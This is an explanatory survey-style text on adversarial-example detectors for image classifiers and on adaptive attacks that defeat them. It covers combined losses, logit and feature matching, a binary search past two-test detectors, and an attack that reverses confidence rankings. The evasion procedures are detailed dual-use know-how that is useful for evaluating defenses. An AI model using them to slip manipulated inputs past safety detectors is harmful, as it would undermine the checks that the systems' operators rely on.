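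Density can miss differences in how neighbours are arranged around a point, because two quite different arrangements can have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a circle by 4 and the volume of an m-dimensional ball by 2ᵐ, so the growth rate gives an estimate of the dimension. Ordinary images should have a low local dimension because they lie near a thin surface. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to lie in regions of much higher dimension, because an attack can alter every pixel independently.

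If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest ordinary examples, from closest to farthest, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ)).

If an input's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.4. If they are at 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate rises to 7.1, because neighbours tend to lie at similar distances in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its surface.

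Ma and colleagues computed this estimate at every layer, typically from the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images, and combined the layers' estimates using logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUC of 98.9% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.4% against the fast gradient method. Combining density and dropout gave AUCs of 93.8% and 70.4% in the same tests.

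They also trained detectors on the fast gradient method alone and tested them on other attacks. The LID detector's AUC stayed between 82% and 93%. A detector based only on dropout uncertainty fell to an AUC of 2.65% on the prolonged iterative attack, so it nearly always ranked the manipulated image as safer than the unmanipulated one. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on a different network.

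### The Mahalanobis distance, with an example

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the comparison with individual neighbours by a summary of each class. They assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, densest at its centre, and that all the clouds have the same shape. From the training data they computed the centre μ_c of each class c and one shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the features spread in each direction. The score is

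M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the list of features. The product after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class centre, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Taking the maximum selects the closest class.

Suppose two features describe cats, centred at (0, 0), and dogs, centred at (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance from an input to a class centre is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

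| Input | Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 9/4 + 0 = 2.25 | 49/4 + 0 = 12.25 | −2.25 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 + 4/0.25 = 16 | 100/4 + 4/0.25 = 41 | −16 |

Both inputs are closest to the cats. B is nearer to the cats' centre in ordinary distance, at 2 compared with 3 for A. But cats often differ from their centre by 3 in the first feature, as A does, and hardly ever by 2 in the second, as B does, so B is far more suspicious when measured by Mahalanobis distance.

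For a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, 95% of points have a squared distance below 5.99. A threshold of −5.99 would therefore reject about 5% of ordinary inputs, and it would accept A and reject B.

Real features are not exactly Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues did not derive the threshold this way. They computed M at several layers and combined the values using logistic regression trained on ordinary and adversarial images. They also shifted each input slightly in the direction that raised its score, which separated unfamiliar images from ordinary ones more clearly.

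Their comparison used a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives two AUCs in per cent. The first is for a detector trained on the attack in that row, and the second is for a detector trained only on the fast gradient method.

| Attack | Density and softmax probability | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 82.3 / 16.2 | 96.3 / 95.4 | 99.6 / 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 81.1 / 76.8 | 88.5 / 71.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 |
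| Carlini–Wagner | 55.9 / 56.3 | 82.2 / 77.5 | 95.8 / 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUC in every row, but against DeepFool its AUC was 13 points lower when it had not been trained on that attack. A detector's results can also differ widely between papers. For LID against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues reported 98.9% and Lee and colleagues 82.2%, but they used different classifiers and may have used different attack settings.

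A detector with a high AUC can also miss many attacks. Lee and colleagues' introduction describes the 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner images rejected at a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of ordinary inputs are wrongly rejected, but their results table lists it as an AUC. That share can be much lower than the AUC. In their tests on unfamiliar images, a basic version of the score had an AUC of 93.9% on house numbers but rejected only 54.5% of them at a 5% false-positive rate.

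### Stability under noise or simplification

Attackers search for very specific changes to an image, so altering the image further may undo the attack. An ordinary photograph of a cat should still be classified as a cat when its colours are slightly coarser. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, classified each image both as received and after simplifying it, and rejected it if the two predictions differed too much.

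One simplification, or squeezer, reduces the number of possible values per pixel. On MNIST, it turns every value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1. If an attacker adds 0.3 to a pixel that started below 0.2, the pixel still becomes 0 and the change disappears. This squeezer does little against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels, but another replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

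The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the softmax probabilities before and after squeezing, so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose an image gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" before squeezing, and 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04 after. The score is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12. If squeezing changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 instead, the score is 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.50. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score.

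Xu and colleagues used only ordinary images to set the threshold, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. The detector therefore needs no examples of attacks, although they did use attacks to choose the best combination of squeezers. They aimed for few false positives because most inputs to a real system are harmless. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a 5% false positive rate still produces about 50 false alarms for every attack.

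For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would accept the image that scored 0.12 and reject the one that scored 1.50. Averaged over as many as eleven attacks, the best combinations detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 55% from the iterative attack and 21% from the fast gradient method. The older, cruder attacks were harder to catch, probably because they make larger changes than needed and squeezing removes only part of them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks could get past the detector with stronger settings.

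*The Odds are Odd* (2019), by Roth and colleagues, replaced squeezing with random noise and examined the logits. It reports that adversarial examples lie in cone-like regions, in very specific directions from the original image. Random noise is likely to push an image out of such a region, back toward its original class. The detector makes several copies of the input, adds different noise to each and computes each copy's logits, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains.

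For a predicted label y and another label z, the score is the average change in the difference between their logits:

g(y, z) = average of [z's logit − y's logit] with noise − [z's logit − y's logit] without noise.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image of a cat so that "dog" has a logit of 6 and "cat" has 5. When noise is added to the image, the average logits are 4 for "dog" and 5.5 for "cat". The "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit rises from −1 to 1.5, so g is 2.5. The detector compares g with its normal values for ordinary images labelled "dog", using a separate threshold for each pair of labels. It can also guess that the label with an unusually large increase is the original class, and so try to correct the decision as well as reject it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a variant that replaces the hand-set thresholds with a small neural network, which takes the clean and noisy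 logits and classifies the image as adversarial or not.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) combines two tests. The first rejects an input if random noise changes the prediction too much. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes this test as similar to the method of Roth and colleagues. An attacker can make an image resist noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class, and the second test is meant to catch this. It runs a gradient attack on the input and counts the steps until the label changes. Ordinary images usually need only a few steps, because ordinary networks are easy to fool, so an input that needs many is suspicious. To pass both tests, a manipulated image must be stable under random noise and still easy to change with a deliberate attack.

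### Reconstruction and generative models

A different approach is to model ordinary images directly and reject inputs that fit the model poorly. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Xu and colleagues describe the compression as a way of reducing the image's dimensions, after which the second half of the network restores its original layout. An autoencoder that has trained only on ordinary images learns to rebuild those well. Meng and Chen assumed that it would rebuild an image off the manifold less accurately. In its simplest form the score is

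‖x − A(x)‖,

where A(x) is the rebuilt image. They set the threshold from ordinary validation images, according to how many of them the user is willing to reject. A very small change to an image also changes the reconstruction error very little, so MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions on the original and rebuilt images, much as feature squeezing does. The classifier then labels the rebuilt version of any image that passes, in case the autoencoder has removed a change that the detector missed.

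Other models assign a probability to the image itself. A PixelCNN, for instance, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions work in which the probabilities from such a model were distributed differently for adversarial and clean images.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used generative models for both classification and detection. A generative classifier chooses the label y with the highest joint probability p(x, y) for the input x. A standard classifier compares the labels only with one another, so it can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. The generative classifier can also reject an input if p(x, y) for the chosen label is unusually low, using a threshold based on the values for training images of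 that class. This resembles the Mahalanobis score, but the model describes the whole image and doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

### Agreement with neighbouring training examples

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the fact that a network transforms an image gradually. A manipulated image of a cat that ends up labelled "dog" still looks like a cat, so in the early layers its nearest training examples may well be cats. By the last layer they are mostly dogs. An ordinary image of a dog should have mainly dogs as neighbours in every layer.

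At each layer, the method finds the training examples nearest to the input. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours with a different label and compares this count with those of a calibration set of ordinary inputs. Suppose the candidate label is "dog", the method finds five neighbours at each of three layers, and 7 of these 15 are not dogs. If only 12 of 1,000 calibration inputs had 7 or more neighbours whose labels differed from the correct one, "dog" has a credibility of 12/1,000, or 0.012. The method chooses the label with the highest credibility and rejects the input if even that credibility is low.

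This use of a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, so the same-distribution condition also applies. For inputs that don't meet it, low credibility is only a sign that something is unusual. The method also has to store features for the training examples at every layer and search them for each new input, but a person can look at the neighbours to see which training images supported the decision.

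### Distance to the decision boundary

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, measured how large a change an input can withstand before its label changes. They call this distance the robustness radius. For a linear classifier, the radius under the L2 distance is

(z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖,

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits of two competing labels and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. With logits of 4 and 2 and a denominator of 8, the radius is 0.25. The numerator is the logit gap, which already ranks ordinary mistakes well on images. The radius also takes into account how fast that gap can shrink as the input changes.

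A deep network has no simple formula for an input's radius, the distance within which no change to the input alters its label. Liu and colleagues instead ran verification methods, which can prove that the label holds within a given distance, on each input as it arrived. Correctly classified inputs had much larger radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. The radii of correctly classified inputs often followed a normal distribution, which gave the researchers a basis for choosing a threshold.

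Hu and colleagues count the steps needed to change an input's label and reject inputs that need too many, while Liu and colleagues reject inputs whose label is too easy to change. Both patterns can occur because attacks stop at different places. DeepFool stops just after crossing a boundary, which leaves a small radius, while an attack that continues can leave a large one. Feinman and colleagues saw the same contrast in dropout uncertainty on CIFAR-10, which rose for 83% of images when the iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed and for 4% when it continued.

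### The assumption behind all of these detectors

All of these methods assume that fooling the classifier leaves a trace in the input that the attacker cannot remove. Grosse and colleagues stated this most directly, writing that, by definition, "adversarial examples must exhibit some statistical differences with the legitimate data". But the definition of an adversarial example requires only a small change and a wrong label, not a difference in density, noise or distance from a boundary. The detectors' inventors found these traces in images made by attackers who mostly had no reason to avoid them.

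In the Mahalanobis example, input B has features (0, 2) and a score of −16, so the detector rejects it. If the attacker can find another small change to the image that keeps the wrong label but moves the features to (0, 0.5), the score rises to −1 and the detector accepts the input. Testing against fixed attacks cannot show whether such a change exists, because those attacks are not designed to search for one.

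## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector needs a change to the image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single function so that an ordinary gradient attack could target both at once. With this method and variations on it, they bypassed all ten detectors they tested in 2017. Researchers who proposed later detectors ran their own adaptive tests, but better attacks defeated several of those detectors in 2020.

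### Turning the detector into an extra class

To find the smallest change to an image x that produces a chosen wrong label t, the Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(highest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ).

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second falls as the score for t rises relative to the other labels' scores, and it stops falling once t's score is higher than all the others by at least κ, so κ controls how confident the wrong decision will be. The constant c balances the two terms. The attack finds a suitable c by binary search, because a value that is too small leaves the label the same and one that is too large changes the image more than necessary.

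Now add a detector network whose output D(x) is positive for inputs it rejects and negative for inputs it accepts. For a classifier with N labels, Carlini and Wagner define a function G with N + 1 outputs. The first N are the classifier's logits. The last stands for the label "adversarial" and equals

(D(x) + 1) · (highest logit).

As long as the highest logit is positive, this extra output exceeds it whenever D(x) is positive, so G labels the input "adversarial". When D(x) is negative, the extra output is lower than the highest logit, and G picks the same label as the classifier.

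Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has reached logits of 6 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 1 for "fox", and the detector's output is 0.5. The extra output is 1.5 × 6 = 9, the largest of the four, so G labels the image "adversarial". The attack now has to get this output below the logit for "dog", as it would for any other class. If it finds a change that keeps the logits about the same but lowers the detector's output to −0.2, the extra output drops to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and G labels the image "dog". Any image that G labels "dog" has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

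Carlini and Wagner kept G on the scale of the logits and mostly linear so that a single value of c would work throughout the search. An extra output that jumped to a million whenever the detector flagged an input would encode the same condition, but it would make the loss vary by several orders of magnitude during the search.

### Ten detectors on two image collections

The ten detectors came from seven papers. Grosse and colleagues proposed the outlier class and the batch test, Gong and Metzen each proposed a detector network, and Feinman and colleagues proposed the kernel density and dropout scores. Three others use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image or a layer's output as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training data vary along each. The tenth blurs the image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it.

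Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then tested an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. They also tested one who knows the type of detector but not its parameters. Where an attack on the classifier and detector together succeeded, they measured how much larger the change to the input had to be than for an undefended classifier. The table gives the sizes of these changes as average L2 distances. For the undefended MNIST classifier, the average is 2.05.

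| Detector | Attacker with no knowledge | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | 98.5% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds; size 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network on pixels | 98% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds; size 2.31 on MNIST |
| Network on internal features | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Size rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Bypassed |
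| Classifier limited to the main PCA components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers | Fails on both | Already failed |
| Batch test | Fails on both | Already failed |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Size 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; size 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
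| Blurring | Corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in size |

The outlier class shows that a detector can have a high detection rate and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. It caught 98.5% of the attacks aimed at the classifier alone, and the classifier labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly. When the attacker targeted the retrained network, the outlier class stopped none of the attacks and only made the change needed to fool the network about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

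Carlini and Wagner counted five of the ten detectors as adding no robustness, three as adding a little, and two as helping only on simple data. This count slightly understates the benefit of dropout, which made the change an attacker needed about five times larger on CIFAR-10. They called dropout the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, although people still could not see even the larger changes on CIFAR-10.

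### Failures that needed no knowledge of the detector

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors had believed even when the attacker did not try to evade them, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. The detector trained on the classifier's internal features caught 99% of images from the fast gradient and saliency-map attacks, but only 81% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. The outlier-class detector and the network trained on pixels caught 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only when they also wrongly rejected 40% of ordinary images, though their inventors had not claimed robustness on that dataset.

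The detector that applies PCA to hidden layers did even worse. It puts each input through a series of checks and rejects any input that fails even one, so false alarms accumulate. Carlini and Wagner's version rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The batch test found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images in sets of 100 on MNIST, or even in sets of 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

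The kernel density detector rejects images with an unusually low density, but Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of their adversarial images on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than the originals.

On MNIST, adversarial images made much more use of the last principal components than ordinary digits did, because of the black border around the digits. Nearly all MNIST digits have border pixels of exactly zero, and the last components consist mostly of those pixels, so an attack that brightens the border even slightly stands out. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference disappears. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the earlier components.

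A related defence discards the later components and classifies what is left. A simple fully connected network was nearly three times as hard to attack when it used 25 components instead of all 784. However, almost any unprotected convolutional network was more accurate and harder to attack than this defended network, so the defence looked useful only because it was compared with a weaker network.

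### Choosing the loss for each detector

Carlini and Wagner used different attacks on different detectors, even with full knowledge of each one. Blurring was the easiest to attack, because averaging 3 × 3 blocks is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights. They treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked the combined network as usual.

For kernel density on MNIST, they added a second loss to the attack:

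max(m − log K(x′), 0),

where K is the density score and m is the median of log K over the training images. This loss is zero once the manipulated image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack ran in two stages, first finding an image with the wrong label and then adjusting it until its density was normal. It estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images, since using all of them at each step would have been slow. The resulting changes, at 3.81, were large enough that people could begin to notice them.

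The dropout detector was harder to evade. Carlini and Wagner first put the dropout uncertainty into G in place of the detector's output, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed the attack's failure to a difference in scale. The uncertainty is calculated from softmax probabilities, while the rest of G consists of logits, so again no value of c worked.

They then attacked the uncertainty score indirectly. Dropout uncertainty is low when the network gives the same output whichever units are switched off. So they drew a set of dropout patterns, treated each as a separate fixed network, and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses across these networks. An image that nearly all of them confidently classify as "dog" has low uncertainty, so the loss needed no uncertainty term. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the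 detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attack.

### Matching the logits of an ordinary image

*The Odds are Odd* detects adversarial inputs by checking whether another label gains on the predicted one when noise is added to the image. On CIFAR-10 with the largest network, this test caught 99.1% of attacks that didn't take it into account. The paper also tested it against an attack designed to evade it, which averaged its gradients over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label would survive noise. The test still caught 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. The paper compared this favourably with the 2% that dropout had caught against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

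Tramèr and colleagues re-examined the test as one of thirteen published defences, all of which they circumvented. To understand why the earlier attack had failed, they split the test's score into two parts. For a predicted label y and another label z, the score is s₁ + s₂, where

s₁ = average of (z's logit − y's logit) with noise,

s₂ = (y's logit − z's logit) without noise.

The detector rejects the input if the sum is too high. A standard gradient attack keeps increasing the wrong label's lead, which makes s₂ abnormally large. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the decision boundary, where s₂ is small but noise easily reverses the decision, so s₁ is large. An attack that averages over noisy copies of the image lowers s₁ but can still push s₂ far above its usual range. On an ordinary image, the top label has a moderate lead that mostly survives noise, and none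 of these attacks was designed to produce that combination.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for it by copying. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for a small change to the original image that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z(x) is the full list of logits. The attack no longer tries to make the wrong label win by as much as possible. It tries to make it win by the same margin, over the same rivals, as in a real image.

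The manipulated cat image in the previous section had a score of 2.5. Suppose the attacker instead makes the image's logits match those of an ordinary dog image, 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and noise changes them to 5.7 and 1.2 on average. Then s₁ is 1.2 − 5.7 = −4.5 and s₂ is 6 − 1 = 5, so the score is only 0.5.

Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise. A slower version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each additional check adds false alarms, so the thresholds had to be more lenient. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the test rejects ordinary images. The detector's inventors had used the same averaging in their own attack, but their objective pushed the classifier's confidence out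 of the normal range.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* independently reached the same result with a slightly different target, the average logits of a whole class. Its attack copies one average for clean images and another for noisy ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the noise test caught at most 2.2% of the images at any of four noise levels.

The same paper then tried to repair the detector by training a small network to recognise the logits of the copied images, which caught 62.7% of them. When the attacker added the new detector's loss to the objective, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, the detector caught 83.1% of the original copying attack but only 2.9% of a new attack aimed at it. These rounds changed only the detector, and the classifier's logits evidently remained easy to steer.

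### Matching features inside a generative classifier

The generative classifier in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* was much more complicated to attack. For each possible label, it encodes the input as a random hidden vector, decodes that vector, and adds up four terms, including how well the decoded input and label match the originals. It repeats this for ten random draws per label. On CIFAR-10, its input is a set of features that a separate, already trained image network computes from the pixels.

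Tramèr and colleagues chose the best-performing of the paper's three detection methods. This method compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the same class, and rejects the input if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large.

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at which of the four terms decided the label. Only the term for label reconstruction differed much from one label to another, so they attacked only that term. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

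Minimising the divergence directly seemed the obvious next step, but it was slow and did not work. Copying was again more effective. When they matched the logits that the classifier decodes from its hidden vectors to those of an ordinary image from another class, 99% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 beat classifier and detector together. They then noticed an even simpler target. The classifier and the detector both depend on the features from the separate image network, so they minimised

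‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²,

where Φ(x) is that list of features. This succeeded every time. The attack did not need to deal with the random draws, the four terms or the divergence, because all of them are computed after the point at which the two images already look alike to the system.

The MNIST version has no separate feature network, and its results were harder to interpret. The classifier's answer depends on random draws, so each adversarial image succeeded about 90% of the time. But the classifier also mislabels unaltered digits in 5% to 10% of repeated attempts, so some of the attack's failures may be noise in the classifier. Fixing the random draws did not change the classifier's accuracy, and with them fixed, an attack on the label term that stopped as soon as the detector accepted the image succeeded 100% of the time.

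### Searching between the clean and the adversarial image

Hu and colleagues tried to limit the attacker's options with two opposed tests, which accept an image only if its label stays the same under random noise but changes within a few steps of a gradient attack.

Their own adaptive attack added up four losses, one for the wrong label and three for evading the tests. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could reduce all four at once, and suspected that the loss for the wrong label drowned out the others. Instead of improving the weights, they dropped the combined loss and used a search that needs no gradient of the detector at all:

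1. Run 100 steps of the standard gradient attack on the clean image x to get a confidently misclassified image x′.
2. Mix the two images as αx′ + (1 − α)x. At α = 1 this is the adversarial image, and at α = 0 it is the clean one.
3. Try the midpoint of the current range of α. If the mixture is stable under noise but takes too many steps to change, move toward the clean image. If it changes easily but isn't stable under noise, move back toward the adversarial image.
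4. Stop when the mixture passes both tests. If it fails both, start again with a new adversarial image.

The mixture never differs from the clean image by more than x′ does, so it stays within the budget. An earlier version of the attack tried 1,000 values of α, but this was slow because the detector runs its own gradient attack on every image it checks. It also sometimes missed the suitable values, because they could all fall between two neighboring samples.

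On CIFAR-10, the binary search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% while the detector caught 0% of the images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector again caught 0%.

An implementation detail may have helped the attacker. The standard L∞ attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount, but Hu and colleagues designed their step counter to move pixels in proportion to the gradient. The gradient can be 100,000 times smaller for a confident decision than for an undecided one, so the number of steps partly measures confidence instead of distance from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been more effective with standard steps, but they did not say how much more. The 0% therefore applies to the detector as published and not necessarily to every version of the idea.

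### Why imitation defeats so many scores

The attack of copying an ordinary image's features is older than most of these detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes it to Sabour and colleagues. Their attack changes a source image, within an L∞ budget, to make its features at one layer of the network as similar as possible to those of a target image from a different class. When Sabour and colleagues converted the copied features back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target image, although the manipulated image still looked like the source.

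The method works against detectors for a simple reason. Let φ(x) be the features at some layer, and suppose the label and the detector's score both depend on the input only through them:

label = h(φ(x)) and score = s(φ(x)).

If a manipulated image x′ has the same features as an ordinary image x_t, so that φ(x′) = φ(x_t), then it gets the same label and the same score, whatever the functions h and s are. The detector cannot reject x′ without also rejecting x_t. A better statistic or a larger detector network doesn't help if it uses the same features. The attacker needs to know which layer s uses, but not s itself.

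An attacker can rarely match a real image's features exactly, but a close match is enough because the detector accepts any score above its threshold. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, dogs were centred at (10, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the threshold was −5.99. Suppose the attacker tries to copy a dog with features (9, 0.2) and only gets as close as (8.5, 0.3). The squared distance to the dogs' centre is 2.25/4 + 0.09/0.25 = 0.92, so the score is −0.92, well above the threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to accept nearly all real dogs, including unusual ones, so the detector also accepts a rough copy of a typical dog.

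This argument depends on how the detector works. If the detector reads several layers, the attacker has to match the earliest of them, since each layer is computed from the one before. If the detector adds noise, the features have to match under noise too, which is why the noise test still detected 10% to 17% of the images when the attacker matched only the logits. Matching early layers may well require a larger change to the image than matching late ones. The argument doesn't apply to a detector that reads the pixels, because the manipulated cat must still look like a cat. But its pixels then differ very little from those of an ordinary cat, which gives such a detector little to detect. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors based on raw pixels did badly even against weak attacks on CIFAR-10.

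Tramèr and colleagues did not use feature matching against Hu and colleagues' detector, and left it as an exercise to find out whether it would work there. Their binary search does show that an attack can pass the two opposed tests together. Passing both was never impossible in itself, since ordinary images routinely do so.

Recent studies also found that attackers can evade detectors they know about. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies images altered so heavily that people can hardly recognise them, while the network keeps its original label with full confidence. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images, but once the attack took the detector into account, it evaded detection and succeeded just as often. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies the more usual small changes. Attacks aimed directly at each of four standard scores bypassed them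 between 97% and 100% of the time.

### Features that are harder to copy

Feature matching depends on a weakness of ordinary networks, whose features can change completely while the image hardly changes at all. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, measured how far this holds for networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against it. They took pairs of images x₁ and x₂ and minimised

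‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R gives the features in the last layer before the logits and δ is the change to the first image. They repeated this with different limits on the L2 size of δ, using a ResNet50 trained normally and another trained adversarially.

With the normal network, the features of x₁ came close to those of x₂ while the image stayed close to the original. With the adversarially trained network, this happened only when the permitted change was much larger than in training, and when the change had no limit, the altered image began to look like x₂. To give a picture of a cat the features of a dog, the attacker had to make it look something like a dog, which is no longer a small change.

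Tramèr and colleagues therefore think logit matching would probably fail against the noise test if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained. They didn't test this, and they suggest that an attack aimed more directly at s₂ might do better. Engstrom and colleagues measured distances between features and did not test any detector. An attacker only needs the wrong label and a score that passes the detector's threshold, which may take much less than closely matching another input's features. The evidence from detectors is mixed so far. A better attack substantially weakened Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors but did not reduce their robust accuracy to zero.

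## Can an attacker corrupt the score without changing the label?

An attacker can change only the scores and leave every label alone, whereas an attacker who evades a detector usually wants the system to accept a wrong label. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 80 errors, rejecting the 100 decisions with the lowest scores cut selective risk from 8% to 3.3%. Suppose an attacker lowers the scores of correct decisions and raises those of wrong ones until all 100 rejected decisions are correct. The classifier still makes 80 errors, but all of them are now among the 900 accepted decisions, so selective risk rises to 80/900, or 8.9%, which is higher than the 8% without rejection. Under Chow's costs with c = 0.2, the total is 80 + 20 = 100, compared with 50 before the attack and 80 without rejection.

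### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack of this kind for image classifiers. It treats each image as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the pixels.
2. If the label is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score. If the label is wrong, move it in the direction that raises the score.
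3. Check the label. If it has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt keeps the label, leave the image as it was.

The attack doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary, so it can succeed with much smaller changes than an attack on the label. Galil and El-Yaniv ran it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the selective risk in per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage, for a white-box attacker. The score is the highest softmax probability, which the ensemble averages over its members.

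| ε | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | Ten ResNet50s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.00005 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.0005 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 13.4 |
| 0.005 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 51.1 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | 24.0 | 22.3 | 22.2 |

Accuracy stayed the same in every row. At ε = 0.0005, both single networks already ranked their decisions worse than chance. At ε = 0.005, EfficientNetB0 was close to the worst possible ranking, which would give 55.8%. Almost all of its 20% most confident decisions were wrong.

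To use the smallest budgets, an attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers to the network. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on this scale, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005. Rounding is less of an obstacle at ε = 0.05, the largest budget in the black-box tests. In those tests, the attacker could get only labels from the target network and had to compute gradients on ten other networks. EfficientNetB0's average selective risk still rose from 6.9% to 30.1% at that budget.

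The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and reject at the same time. On CIFAR-10, a version with 77.8% coverage had a selective risk of 0.67%, which an attack with ε = 0.005 raised to 8.29%. The network's error rate over all images was 6.46%, so if it had accepted every image it misclassified, its selective risk would have been 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. Under attack, the network was therefore rejecting almost none of its errors.

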